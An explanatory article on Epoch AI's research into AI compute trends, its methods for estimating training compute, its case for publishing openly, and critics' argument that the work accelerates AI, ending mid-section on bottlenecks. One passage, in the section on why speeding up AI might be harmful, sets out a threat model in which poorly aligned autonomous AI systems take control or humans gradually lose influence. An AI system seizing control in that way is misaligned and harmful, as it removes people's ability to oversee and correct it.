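# Epoch AI's case for publishing AI trend research openly, and its early critics

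## What Epoch AI publishes and why anyone would object

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research organisation that studies how fast artificial intelligence is advancing and why. It collects figures on the computing power, data and money that go into AI systems, tests what the systems can do, projects both trends forward, and publishes most of the results openly. Policymakers, journalists, academics and AI companies use this research. Since 2022, people worried about the dangers of advanced AI have disagreed about whether Epoch should publish it. Epoch argues that open data helps everyone make better decisions and that AI companies already have most of the information. Its critics reply that the data also helps companies and investors plan larger systems, and some people would prefer to share sensitive findings only with selected readers.

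### Origins and funding

Epoch AI grew out of a group of volunteers who began compiling data on machine learning models in 2021, according to its *Making sense of AI*. In February 2022 the group published a paper on the growth of computing power in AI, and in April its members founded Epoch to take the work further. In the launch announcement, Epoch AI named seven founders: Jaime Sevilla (who became director), Tamay Besiroglu, Lennart Heim, Pablo Villalobos, Edu Roldán, Marius Hobbhahn and Anson Ho. Their stated mission was to clarify "when and how transformative AI capabilities will be developed". By transformative AI they meant systems that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. They expected grantmakers, policymakers and technical researchers to use the answers.

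Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave the new organisation $1.96 million in June 2022. *Epoch — General Support (2022)* lists the grant under Open Philanthropy's focus area of potential risks from advanced AI. Because Epoch's founding money was meant for reducing the dangers of AI, an objection on safety grounds is more awkward for Epoch than it would be for an ordinary market research firm.

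In its first years Epoch was not a separate legal entity. Rethink Priorities, a research charity, acted as its fiscal sponsor and ran much of its administration. Epoch counted 13 staff in its impact report for 2022. In early 2025 it left its sponsor and became an independent nonprofit with its own board, according to its review of the year (Epoch AI, 2026). It spent $5 million that year and had 21 full-time staff. Coefficient Giving remains by far the largest donor. Its grants listed in Epoch AI's *Our funding* total about $47.8 million since 2022, nearly half of it from a single grant in October 2026. Epoch also earns money from commissioned work for governments, investors and AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

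### The range of output

Epoch's work centres on databases. Its database of AI models dates from the 2022 paper and covered just over 100 systems when Epoch launched. By 24 November 2026 it held more than 3,700, the oldest from 1950, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Entries record details such as a model's size and how much data and computing power its developers used to train it. Other databases cover AI chips and their sales, clusters of chips, and large data centres, whose construction Epoch follows through satellite images and building permits.

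Epoch's staff use the databases to estimate trends, and they publish many of these estimates as short notes built around one chart. In October 2026, for instance, they estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In a note the following month, they estimated the growth in Anthropic's spending on computing at fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

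Epoch's forecasts and scaling studies extend such trend lines and look for what might change them. Scaling means improving AI systems by training them with more computing power and data. *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, extends the trends in computing power, electricity and data to the end of the decade and examines each possible bottleneck. It concludes that all of them can likely be overcome. A separate economic model, GATE, describes how investment in AI could lead to automation, higher output and still more investment.

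Epoch measures AI models' abilities as well as inputs. It wrote FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that OpenAI commissioned, and it runs AI developers' models on this and other benchmarks. Individual tests become too easy within a year or two, so Epoch also combines scores from more than three dozen tests into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Publication is the default for all of this. The exceptions are mostly client work, such as advice to governments on sensitive matters.

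### How a compute figure is made

Epoch became known for its work on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly a single addition or multiplication. Outsiders can't measure the total directly, so Epoch usually has to estimate it.

For a language model the estimate needs only two inputs. A model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from text that its developers have cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out the count. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, another 4 FLOP. That gives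 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

OpenAI's GPT-3 is a convenient example because its developers disclosed both inputs. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Six times 175 billion times 300 billion is 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. The paper's appendix gives 3.14 × 10^23, and the difference comes from rounding the number of parameters. The rule leaves out some operations, though the paper puts the largest omission at typically less than 10% of the total. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, one counts only the active parameters.

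When developers keep the size of a model or its data to themselves, the hardware offers another way in:

training compute ≈ number of chips × running time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a real training run achieves. It falls well short of 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) reports that GPT-3 was trained on 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips for 14.8 days, with each chip running at 24.6 trillion operations a second. The V100's peak is 125 trillion, so utilisation was about 20%. Multiplying chips, time and speed gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP again.

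The match is not a confirmation, because Patterson and colleagues calculated the 14.8 days from the total that OpenAI had already published, using a chip count from an Nvidia press release and a speed from OpenAI. Somebody who knew only the number of chips and days would have had to guess the utilisation. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* suggests 30% for large language models, which would put GPT-3 at 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about 50% more than the true figure. This is why Epoch prefers to count operations where it can. In the few cases where its researchers could apply both methods to the same model, the results differed by at most a factor of 1.7.

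How much of this is public varies from model to model. Peak chip speeds are on the manufacturers' datasheets. For GPT-3, the parameters, tokens and total compute are in the paper. For Image GPT, released the same year, OpenAI's blog post mentioned only "roughly 2500 V100-days" of training, from which Epoch's staff estimated 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP by assuming a number format and 30% utilisation. For GPT-4, they had to guess the hardware and training time from secondhand reports. When there aren't even rumours, they can estimate a model's compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute they know.

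Epoch labels its entries by how precise they are. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, there is 90% confidence that the true value lies within a factor of 3 of the recorded one for "Confident" entries, a factor of 10 for "Likely" entries, and a factor of about 30 for "Speculative" entries, which include GPT-4. An entry can be precise but only repeat what the developer has published, while an entry about something the developer withheld can be very rough. Epoch would like more of its entries to be precise, and in *Please Report Your Compute* it asked developers to report their compute routinely, partly because regulators could base rules on the figure.

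### From single models to a trend

To get a growth rate, researchers plot many such estimates against publication date, on a scale where each step up is an order of magnitude (a factor of ten), and fit a straight line. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) did this for 123 milestone systems in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, the paper that led to Epoch's founding. Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 20 months. Afterwards, compute for most models grew by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of four, which means it doubled every six months.

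A threefold error in one entry hardly changes a trend line that spans several orders of magnitude, but the choice of models changes it a good deal. In *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), Sevilla and colleagues put the very large systems that companies began to train in late 2015 on a separate line and found a slower doubling time of about 10 months, with a plausible range of 8 to 17 months. They had only 16 such systems and said they were not confident that the separation was real. Earlier estimates were 3.4 months (Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez at OpenAI in 2018, from 15 systems) and more than two years (Alex Lyzhov in 2021, with seven newer models added). The paper's web version now refers readers to a later Epoch estimate that the compute used to train frontier models, the largest of their day, grows four- to fivefold a year.

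These rates matter because compute predicts performance, at least roughly. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data and compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form as

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

Here L is the error, C the compute (or the model's size, or its data), and L∞ a floor that scaling cannot get below. Researchers fit the constants A and α to experiments. The exponent α tends to be small. Kaplan and colleagues, who left out the floor, found about 0.05 for compute, so ten times the compute cuts the error by only about 11%. That return is modest but predictable, so a company can budget for it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta's engineers did this. They trained small models with between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP, fitted a scaling law, and extended it to the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP they had available for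 the full-size model. The formula gave a size of 402 billion parameters, and they built a model with 405 billion.

Epoch also studies algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods that let developers reach the same performance with less compute. Because of these improvements, a fixed amount of compute can produce a better model each year.

### One number, several users

Suppose the compute used to train the largest models grows fourfold a year. A regulator who wants rules for only the most powerful systems can use that rate to choose a threshold and estimate how long it will last. A threshold set a hundred times above today's largest model would hold for a little over three years. Epoch AI's *AI models* mentions that some regulatory frameworks draw a line at 10^23 FLOP, which GPT-3 had already crossed in 2020. But a company can use the same rate to forecast what its rivals will train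 next and order chips to match, and an investor can treat it as a reason to fund the purchase. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), Sevilla accepted that many of Epoch's projects may help to advance AI, but added that this was not their purpose. The dispute is over whether the benefit to regulators is worth the help to companies and investors, and whether Epoch could help regulators without helping the others.

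The critics fear a capabilities externality, which occurs when research done for another purpose also helps someone build more capable AI. When the help consists of facts, it is also an information hazard, meaning a risk that arises from spreading true information. How serious either is depends on counterfactual availability, meaning whether the same information would have reached the same people anyway, and how soon. GPT-3's compute was clearly already available, because OpenAI had published the total two years before Epoch existed. The trend is harder to judge. OpenAI's staff had published their own growth rate in 2018, and a well-staffed company could have assembled the 123 estimates of 2022 itself, largely from public papers. It is much less clear whether any company had done so or would have bothered.

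## Epoch's reasons for publishing openly

On its website, under the words "Publish openly", Epoch AI commits to publishing all its research by default and showing how it reached its conclusions, so that other researchers can build on them. *Longest training run*, like the rest of Epoch's output, carries a licence that lets anyone use, copy and redistribute it as long as they credit the authors. The terms are the same for a ministry and a company planning a data centre, and Epoch gives up most of its control over how its work is used.

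The commitment also affects which paid work Epoch accepts. In *What is Epoch?* (June 2025), Sevilla listed public release among the things Epoch considers before taking on a client. Epoch had studied compute trends for ARIA, a British government research funder, and biological sequence models for Sentinel Bio, which funds work against pandemics. Both clients received a short private report, and Epoch released the data it had collected. Sevilla was less sure about testing AI companies' unreleased models. The work would give his staff useful practice, but the companies might insist on confidentiality agreements that would keep Epoch from sharing some of what it learned.

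Sevilla has explained the reasons for this policy mainly in a June 2022 forum thread, an October 2024 podcast and the June 2025 essay. His three main arguments are that governments need the data, that AI companies mostly have it already, and that people in general make better decisions when they know more.

### Governments need to know what drives AI

*Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* is an October 2024 episode of AXRP, a podcast about the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In it, Daniel Filan asked Sevilla which decisions Epoch's work might change. Sevilla answered that policymaking was a really important way for the work to have influence. He said that governments around the world had become much more interested in AI over the previous two years, and that to govern it, they wanted to understand "which levers drive development and how they can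 regulate them".

Sevilla's main example was compute, which strongly affects how capable an AI system is and which officials can measure and restrict. Few other inputs have all of these properties. A better training method may matter just as much, but it can spread through papers and conversations, so officials cannot stop it at a border. A rule based on compute also needs a threshold. Sevilla suspected, but did not know, that American officials had looked at Epoch's data when they chose 10^26 FLOP for the US executive order on AI.

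Officials also need to know about timing. Sevilla told Filan that one of Epoch's biggest open questions was when AI would reach different levels of automation, and how quickly the world would go from little automation to a lot. Whether a policy is feasible depends on the answer. For example, a retraining programme that takes ten years to set up is of little use if most of the automation happens in the first three.

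Epoch had made versions of this argument from the start. Its *2022 impact report* said that staff wanted to "enable better governance" by gathering information on timing and studying which levers can influence AI progress. The following year, *Please Report Your Compute* argued that if developers reported their compute, people could also forecast new abilities better and see how much of AI's improvement comes from scale and how much from new algorithms. Regulators should care about that split as well, because a limit on compute will restrain progress if most of it comes from scale. If most comes from algorithms, developers will soon be able to do under the limit what once took more compute than it allows.

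Epoch's policy argument is that governments will make decisions about AI whatever Epoch does, and that to make good ones they must know which inputs matter and how fast those inputs are growing. Officials seldom know this, and the companies that do have become more reluctant to share it. Somebody outside the companies should therefore collect the information and pass it on.

That conclusion is narrower than Epoch's policy. It supports giving the data to governments, which Epoch could do privately, since it already advises some of them on sensitive matters. Sevilla gave a further reason for publishing in 2025, when he wrote that it lets Epoch AI reach audiences that it "would not have thought of". A ministry would also find it hard to defend a threshold based on a confidential estimate, because legislators, courts and the press all have a say in what becomes of a rule. In Sevilla's example,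 Epoch might estimate how many developers a proposed threshold would affect, and point out that the threshold would have to rise if the government wanted to keep that number small. If the estimate were public, opponents and supporters of the rule could argue from the same figures.

Companies can use the same figures to speed up AI, so the policy argument for publishing them is much stronger if AI developers would learn nothing new from Epoch.

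### AI companies already know most of it

Many of Filan's listeners were worried about existential risk. Towards the end of the AXRP interview, he asked whether Epoch's research would tell people how to make AI well, and whether anyone should worry about that.

Sevilla conceded that "having a better understanding of AI naturally helps people build better AI." But he thought a lot of Epoch's work covered things "already internally known within companies", and he doubted that it was critical to what the companies were doing. In his view, researchers have no control over how others use their work. He thought publishing might speed up AI or make certain uses of it more likely, but would also leave everyone better informed and better prepared. He said it was "hard to say" whether the benefits outweighed the risks.

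He was no more certain about how fast AI should advance. Slower progress would leave more time to think, but faster progress might sooner produce systems that could help researchers make AI do what people want. Some days he favoured going slowly, and on others he thought going a bit faster was worth the risk. He found the risk of losing control of AI especially hard to think about, but he had been pleasantly surprised by how sensibly governments were responding to nearer dangers.

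More than two years earlier, Sevilla had given a different reason for expecting little harm. *Announcing Epoch* (Sevilla, Villalobos and colleagues, 2022) introduced the organisation on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to do good as effectively as possible. A commenter, ofer, asked how Epoch decided what to study and how to communicate it, saying that getting many people excited about scaling could be counterproductive. On 29 June 2022 Sevilla replied that talking about scaling was unlikely to "goad major companies to invest much more in AI", since they already had huge incentives.

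These two replies are separate claims, though people who defend Epoch sometimes treat them as one. The 2024 reply is that the companies' staff already have most of the information, so they learn little when Epoch publishes it. The 2022 reply is that the prospect of profit already drives the companies to invest, so more talk about scaling will hardly change how much they spend. Either could be true without the other. A company's researchers might know every trend in Epoch's database and still need an outside chart to persuade their board to pay for a larger cluster. A company that is already buying every chip it can get wouldn't spend more because of a chart, but it might still learn from Epoch how to train a better model on the chips it has.

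The claims also apply to different kinds of research. The claim about money answers worries about hype, and it is reasonable for a graph showing that the largest models keep getting larger. It has little bearing on technical results that could help engineers use their compute better. For those, Epoch has to rely on the claim that companies already know them. Sevilla said in 2024 that this was true of "a lot of" the work, which leaves room for exceptions. A year later he wrote that Epoch AI had advanced research on scaling laws and gone to great lengths to study the bottlenecks to scaling. Frontier labs may already have known results that were new to the published research, but that would need to be checked for each result.

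Sevilla wrote about huge incentives in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Hardly anyone would now deny that AI companies have strong reasons to invest, but that doesn't establish whether those reasons were already so strong in June 2022 that publicity made no difference.

#### Who knows what

Epoch AI publishes openly in large part because, as Sevilla wrote in the 2025 essay, a few people who work closely with AI will by default hold most of the information about it. Policymakers, journalists, other industries and researchers outside the AI companies are left with what Epoch AI calls a "limited and delayed view".

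Google's engineers know how much compute they used to train Gemini Ultra, their largest model of late 2023, but Epoch's staff had to estimate it, once from the hardware and once from benchmark scores. The two methods gave similar answers, around 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Sevilla told Filan in the AXRP interview that the estimate could be off by a factor of five. When training compute grows fourfold a year, a factor of five is about fourteen months of growth.

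The delay arises because Epoch dates a model by its public release, which is often when outsiders first hear of it. Sevilla said one should expect the models that companies are testing internally to be potentially two or even four times larger than released models. At the same growth rate, that puts outsiders six months to a year behind the state of the art.

Publication helps outsiders most if insiders have exact, current figures and outsiders have rough, old ones. A donor who described their gift as a token amount reached the same conclusion independently in an undated comment on Epoch's Manifund fundraising page, *Investigating and informing the public about the trajectory of AI*. The donor expected the leading AI companies to know the field much better than most people do, so that Epoch "adds less value to them".

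This is a good argument about the few companies at the frontier, but it doesn't cover others who might want to build AI or pay for it. Investors deciding whether to fund a chip order, start-ups with no research department, and governments considering a national AI programme are also outsiders, with the same limited and delayed view as journalists and regulators. If publication most helps the people who know least, it may help these builders and funders a good deal. Epoch can't use outsiders' ignorance as a reason to publish and then count only the outsiders who will use the data to govern AI.

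Sevilla has been open about having investors among his readers. In the 2025 essay, he explained the point of the data work by calling up-to-date data "crucial for decisions in investments, governance and elsewhere". Data that is crucial to investment decisions must change some of them. It needn't increase investment, since a forecast of power shortages could persuade a fund to stay out. Sevilla's statement is also consistent with his 2022 reply, because that reply was about major companies. But for the same reason, the reply doesn't reassure someone who worries about money coming from elsewhere.

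The argument has a gap even for the frontier labs, because "internally known within companies" could mean that each lab knows its own figures or that it also knows its rivals', and only the first is obvious. Earlier in the interview, Sevilla said he was a bit sad that the labs had become so reluctant to share details, and thought the world would be better off if they were more open about the resources they used. He found the reluctance understandable up to a point, because a compute figure is "useful information for your competitors to some extent". But if OpenAI would benefit from knowing Google's figure, it could also benefit from a good public estimate. How much it would benefit depends on whether its own staff have already made an estimate at least as good.

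The donor on Manifund considered some of these risks and judged them tolerable. One was that Epoch's work would convince more people that AI is important, and that some of them would join the race. The donor thought this mattered little because so many people already believed it. The other was that clear public comparisons would show lagging companies how far behind they were and make them hurry. The donor weighed this against the benefit of the leader learning that it is ahead, and gave the Cold War "missile gap" as an example. In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in long-range missiles. It was not, and better information would have removed one reason to build more missiles. The example applies to a leader that wrongly believes it is losing, but it is less reassuring about a leader that learns a rival really is close.

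### People decide better when they know more

Epoch's broadest argument applies regardless of who already has the information. Sevilla wrote in 2025 that Epoch AI pursues its mission because people who collectively know more about AI will make "better decisions on average". He added that he would not agree with every decision that Epoch's work informed. He argued that more people will use the data well than badly, and that evidence will make the conversation smarter.

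He came to this view out of frustration. He told Filan that as a doctoral student in AI, he was surprised that nobody had systematically analysed the trends that mattered. There was very little beyond OpenAI's 2018 post on compute, and he found this wild because people around him thought the technology would be so important. He and Pablo Villalobos began the list of models that became Epoch's database. He now hopes that people planning for AI will base their decisions on "facts rather than vibes", since AI could turn out to be the next industrial revolution.

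Openness also lets other people check the work. Epoch's figures often contain guesses, such as how efficiently a company ran its chips, and a reader who can see a guess can replace it with a better one and recalculate. The donor on Manifund, for example, thought Epoch had made a mistake by using the total number of parameters for a model that activates only some of them at a time. Epoch then defended its choice in its newsletter, and the donor found the argument compelling. If the figure had been in a private memo to one ministry, there would probably have been no challenge or explanation. Nobody can tell in advance which reader will spot an error, which is a reason to publish rather than rely on a short list of reviewers.

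Epoch does not always publish its work immediately. In the same interview, Sevilla described an economic model of AI's future that already worked internally and that he found very insightful. He expected to need at least another six months before sharing it, because his team had not thoroughly vetted it and he did not want to publish results he wasn't confident in.

The phrase "on average" soon drew criticism. When Epoch AI posted the 2025 essay on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss the dangers of AI, one reader agreed that better information should lead to better decisions by default. But the reader wrote that three Epoch employees had just made "an incredibly bad decision" despite being far better informed than most people. The reader presumably meant the employees who had left to found Mechanize, a start-up that wants to enable AI to automate work. Another comment was that people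 had once expected the internet to bring an age of enlightenment.

One decision by a few people is weak evidence against a claim about averages, but the claim leaves out differences in people's goals. The founders of Mechanize and the reader who disapproved of them may well have agreed about the trends and disagreed about what to do with them. Better data corrects mistakes of fact without bringing people's goals together, and someone who wants to automate the economy sooner will use good data to do that.

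A decision can be better for the person who makes it without being better for everyone. Suppose two companies would both prefer to build slowly, but each is afraid of falling behind. A public estimate shows each that the other is ordering more chips, so both order more too. Each has made a sensible decision based on accurate information, but they end up in a race that neither wanted. Sevilla's argument works less well where people compete like this. It works best where they mostly want the same thing and are mistaken about the facts, as when a government is trying to write a rule that covers only the most powerful systems.

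Some decisions also matter more than others, which an average can hide. If Epoch's data slightly improves thousands of choices by officials, journalists and researchers, and slightly speeds up a few choices by companies that could build dangerous systems, most decisions have improved. Someone who thinks nearly all the risk lies in the companies' choices would still consider the result harmful.

### From AI safety circles to society at large

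Epoch's intended audience has changed since 2022, and its case for openness has changed with it. The discussion under the launch announcement was largely among people who already worried about AI. Sevilla told them he wished more people thought about how publications can do harm, especially in AI. But he believed that among effective altruists, particularly in AI safety, "the pendulum has swung too far" towards caution, and that they would benefit from discussing these issues more openly.

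He argued for only somewhat more openness than was usual at the time, and said that Epoch still had a responsibility to be mindful of how its work could do harm. Epoch had an internal procedure for objections and shared some unpublished work privately. In his reply to a commenter, he said that effective altruists and other people invested in AI safety would benefit from seeing the current best guesses of those who spent the most time on the subject.

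The founders wrote the announcement with similar readers in mind. A footnote in Epoch AI's *Announcing Epoch* cites a post by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to show why the timing of AI matters to technical researchers. Shlegeris had argued that the speed of AI's "takeoff", its transition from modest to transformative abilities, is highly relevant to research on alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The founders also released their dataset on training compute, which they described as a way to build up a field of AI forecasting.

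By October 2024 Sevilla was talking first about governments, and about everyone being better prepared. In June 2025 he described the mission as improving society's understanding of where AI is heading, for a broad audience that included policy experts, journalists and AI developers. *Epoch impact report 2025*, published in January 2026, describes the mission in equally general terms, as sharing up-to-date information about the trajectory of AI and making sense of it. Epoch AI's website now says it wants to be useful to anyone working towards good outcomes from AI, "from governments to entrepreneurs". The founders had wanted to reach policymakers from the beginning, so only the emphasis changed, but that change affects the argument for publishing openly.

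Epoch's 2022 case for publishing openly invited an obvious objection. If the main beneficiaries were a few hundred people who work on AI safety, Epoch could have given them most of what they needed by sending its best guesses to a private mailing list. Its later case, that publishing informs society at large, is a much better reason to publish because a mailing list can't do that, as long as society does learn something from the research.

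The wider audience also changes the argument Epoch has to make about harm. In 2022 Sevilla defended talking about scaling by arguing that it would hardly affect what the major companies spent. In 2025 he named AI developers among the intended readers, and justified even the projects that may advance AI by their main purpose, which was public understanding. He also declared Epoch AI neutral on whether advancing AI is good for society. The newer defence holds even if the companies do learn something, so it depends less on evidence about what they already knew and more on evidence that the public benefits. A good purpose does not reduce the side effect of advancing AI, so the benefit has to be large enough to outweigh it.

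## The objection that trend research helps companies and investors scale up

Epoch's critics argue that its research encourages companies and investors to build larger AI systems sooner, and sometimes helps them do it. They wrote very little of this down before 2025. The earliest dated version is a question a commenter asked two days after Epoch's launch, and the fullest is a forum post from almost three years later.

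### A question under the launch announcement

In the June 2022 announcement, Sevilla and colleagues mentioned that The Economist, the OECD and the statistics site Our World in Data had featured their paper on compute trends. The Economist's article caught the attention of ofer, the commenter whom Sevilla would answer by pointing to companies' huge incentives. ofer noted that the magazine had shown Epoch's work under the title "The blessings of scale", and warned that "getting many people more hyped about scaling up ML models" could be counterproductive. (ML stands for machine learning.)

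ofer stopped short of calling the coverage harmful. They wrote that analyses of AI's future can be extremely beneficial, partly because publication informs many people, and added that they were not claiming the article did more harm than good. Other readers seem to have thought ofer's question a fair one, since their votes gave it 21 points, compared with 13 and 11 for Sevilla's two replies.

This is a good example because Epoch had so little control over how the magazine presented its work. The paper measured how fast training compute was growing, and the magazine put the word "blessings" above it. A researcher who wants to avoid creating hype therefore has to consider who will repeat a finding and how they will describe it, as well as whether it is correct.

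Sevilla accepted part of ofer's objection, that attention could do harm. Later in the thread he recalled at least three occasions when Epoch had dropped a project or cut something from an article because of concerns such as drawing attention to a topic.

Hardly anyone pursued the objection in public. EA Forum's *Epoch AI*, an index page last edited in July 2024, lists only two posts about the organisation: the launch announcement, with 11 comments, and the impact report for 2022, with one. Most of the other commenters on the announcement offered congratulations. In *The Big Nonprofits Post* (thezvi, 2024), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed dozens of organisations for donors, including many that work on AI risk, but Epoch was not among them. Its absence is not evidence for either side, because he mostly covered groups that had applied to one grant programme and warned readers not to take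 an omission as criticism.

The public record shows that the worry existed in 2022, but not how many people shared it. Few people may have been worried, or some may have written to Epoch privately, since anyone who thinks that information about scaling is dangerous has a reason not to discuss it in public. Sevilla at first downvoted a follow-up question about how often staff had objected to a publication, partly to discourage further conversation, but he later decided he had been overthinking it and withdrew the vote.

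### Claybrough's charge of acceleration

The fullest statement of the objection is a short LessWrong post by Jonathan Claybrough, a software engineer who had moved into AI safety. It appears below a comment from 16 April 2025 in his comment history, so he wrote it before that date, probably in the first months of the year, and before three of Epoch's employees announced their start-up, Mechanize. By then Epoch had a podcast, a set of benchmarks and much more money than in 2022. Claybrough develops ofer's worry, but he was judging a larger organisation, so his post isn't evidence of what critics thought at the beginning.

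Claybrough wrote that Epoch was doing a lot of work that would accelerate AI research and development. He said, for example, that it was telling investors and policymakers that AI is "a huge economic deal", showing them which bottlenecks to work around, and building benchmarks that developers could optimise for. Many people on LessWrong assume that nobody yet knows how to align artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Claybrough argued that if they are right, Epoch was increasing the risk of catastrophe.

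Claybrough also complained that Epoch had left out the dangers of AI. The speakers in its latest podcast episode had talked at length about AI replacing human workers within 5 to 10 years, but he said they had not even hinted at the dangers. This makes his first complaint more serious, because a forecast that AI will soon do most jobs could alarm a politician or attract an investor, and the investor has the clearer reason to act if the forecasters never mention danger. However, most listeners of a specialist podcast may already have heard that AI could be dangerous.

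Claybrough framed his objection as a question, which he said was sincere. Epoch's funders included Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who both appeared to care about existential risk, so he asked what he was missing. He suggested several possible answers. The funders might want forecasts to help them decide how much to spend on safety. Epoch's staff might think the risk was low, expect governments to manage AI better if they knew what was coming, or be waiting for a better moment to talk about danger. Sevilla replied by describing his own beliefs about the risk.

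The post describes Epoch's output fairly. But Claybrough didn't name any investor who had put money into AI because of Epoch, or any company that had changed its plans. He inferred the effect from the kind of work Epoch does, which is reasonable grounds for concern, but we can't tell from it how much faster AI is advancing as a result.

After the Mechanize announcement, other people criticised Epoch for a different reason. In *casebash's shortform*, an undated series of comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, the user casebash wrote that the argument for Epoch doing more good than harm was now "significantly weaker". casebash still used Epoch as a main source in many cases, but wanted a second forecasting organisation that people could trust with "potentially dual use insights", meaning findings that can serve both good and harmful ends. The departures are better evidence about whom Epoch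 hired than about whether it should publish, because the three founders would have learned most of the same things there even if Epoch had kept every result private.

### Why speeding up AI might be harmful

The objection assumes that faster AI progress is bad. Elsewhere on LessWrong, Claybrough gave a simple version of the reasoning. People are steadily improving AI. If they deploy powerful autonomous systems while alignment methods and governance are as weak as they are today, those systems could take control, or people could gradually lose their influence as society comes to depend on AI. Alignment methods and governance therefore need to be as good as possible by the time anyone can build such systems. Claybrough listed three ways to help: slowing dangerous AI development, speeding up alignment research, and speeding up governance.

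Suppose, for illustration, that researchers and governments need another 15 years, at their present pace, to be ready for dangerous systems, and that companies will be able to build them in 12. Researchers and governments would then be ready three years too late. If outside research helps the companies get there a year sooner, the gap grows to four years. This could happen even if nobody intends harm and no company is unusually careless.

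The shortfall doesn't grow if the same research speeds up the preparations just as much. Epoch could be defended on these grounds, because Claybrough thought that spreading knowledge to policymakers and the public would speed up good governance, and Epoch says it does this. But he meant knowledge of how AI could cause a catastrophe and how to prevent one. A chart of chip sales provides little of that knowledge, so it makes sense that he objected to Epoch's silence about risk as well as its forecasts.

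This reasoning does not require a high probability of disaster. One participant in the discussion under casebash's comments thought the existential risk from AI was low, though at least something like 1 in 1,000, and still thought that "even a very low X-risk is very bad". If AI is delayed, people wait longer for its benefits and some die before it arrives, but extinction would deprive everyone of those benefits, including all the people who would have lived afterwards. Someone who gives much weight to future generations can therefore accept a long delay in return for a small reduction in risk.

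The case for delay depends on how fast AI is already moving. Delay is safer only if people use the extra time to prepare and nothing worse happens in the meantime. When one of Mechanize's founders argued that faster progress would bring large medical and economic benefits to people alive today, casebash replied that AI was already going incredibly fast and asked why anyone would "throw more fuel on the fire". But casebash granted that if AGI were far enough away, there might be a case for speeding it up so that it arrived before biotechnology caused a catastrophe.

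### Four routes from publication to faster AI

ofer and Claybrough described several ways in which trend research might speed up AI. Each needs different things to be true, and an answer to one may leave the others untouched.

#### Attracting money

A chart of rising compute might persuade people to put money into AI that they would otherwise have put elsewhere, which is what ofer meant by hype. Investors don't even have to read the research, because a headline about it can be enough.

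Investment encouraged by trend research can speed up AI only if the money is new to the field and companies are short of money. An investor who sells shares in one AI company to buy into another changes who builds the next system, but probably not when it gets built. If companies are short of chips instead, more money will at first mostly raise chip prices, although higher prices will eventually encourage manufacturers to build more factories.

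A rough calculation shows how much money it would take. Suppose that the compute used for the largest models grows fourfold a year, and that extra investment makes every training run 10% larger than it would have been. Each level of compute then arrives earlier by

ln(1.10) / ln(4) ≈ 0.07 years

or about 25 days. If the runs were only 1% larger, the gain would be less than three days. A research group would have to be extraordinarily influential to raise the whole industry's spending on training by 10%. A 1% rise is easier to imagine, but nobody could detect it in the figures or trace it to a particular chart. The worry about hype is therefore hard to confirm and hard to rule out. Influence was easier to have when the industry was small, since a given sum was then a larger share of what companies spent.

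#### Showing that scaling will pay

Some companies and investors have the money and already know about AI, but aren't sure that a much larger model would earn back its cost. Good evidence could settle that question for them. Claybrough says Epoch informs investors that "yes" AI matters hugely to the economy, and the "yes" seems to address investors who were already wondering whether it does.

Suppose a training run costs $1 billion and will bring in $2 billion if the model succeeds and nothing if it fails. A company that puts the chance of success at 40% expects to get back $800 million, so it declines. If a careful outside forecast raises its estimate to 60%, it expects $1.2 billion and goes ahead. The same forecast would make no difference to a company that already put the chance at 90%, or to one that moved from 10% to 30%. It changes the decision only when the company's estimate is already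 fairly close to 50%, the break-even point.

The company also has to trust the outsiders' analysis at least as much as its own, and Epoch's independence helps with this. A chip manufacturer has an obvious interest in forecasting huge demand for chips, so a nonprofit that shows its data and states its uncertainty is much more convincing. Epoch would find it hard to earn regulators' trust without also earning that of investors.

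The objection also assumes that trend research encourages investment. It can discourage investment too, for instance by showing that returns are falling or that electricity will run out. The scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues fitted could be read either way, because the gains it describes are small but predictable. Epoch's *AI in 2030* concludes that companies can likely overcome every bottleneck until the end of the decade, which is good news for somebody deciding whether to build a data centre.

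#### Pointing out bottlenecks

A company that has decided to scale up still has to work out what will hold it back. Training a larger model takes chips, electricity, data and fast connections between machines, and the scarcest of these sets the limit. Spending more on the others is largely wasted until the shortage eases. If a company knows two or three years ahead which input will run short, it can order it early.

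Epoch's 2024 study of whether scaling could continue through 2030 is an example of what Claybrough meant. It identified electric power as the constraint likely to limit scaling first, followed by chip manufacturing, and noted that a company willing to pay for new power stations could get much more power if it planned three to five years ahead.

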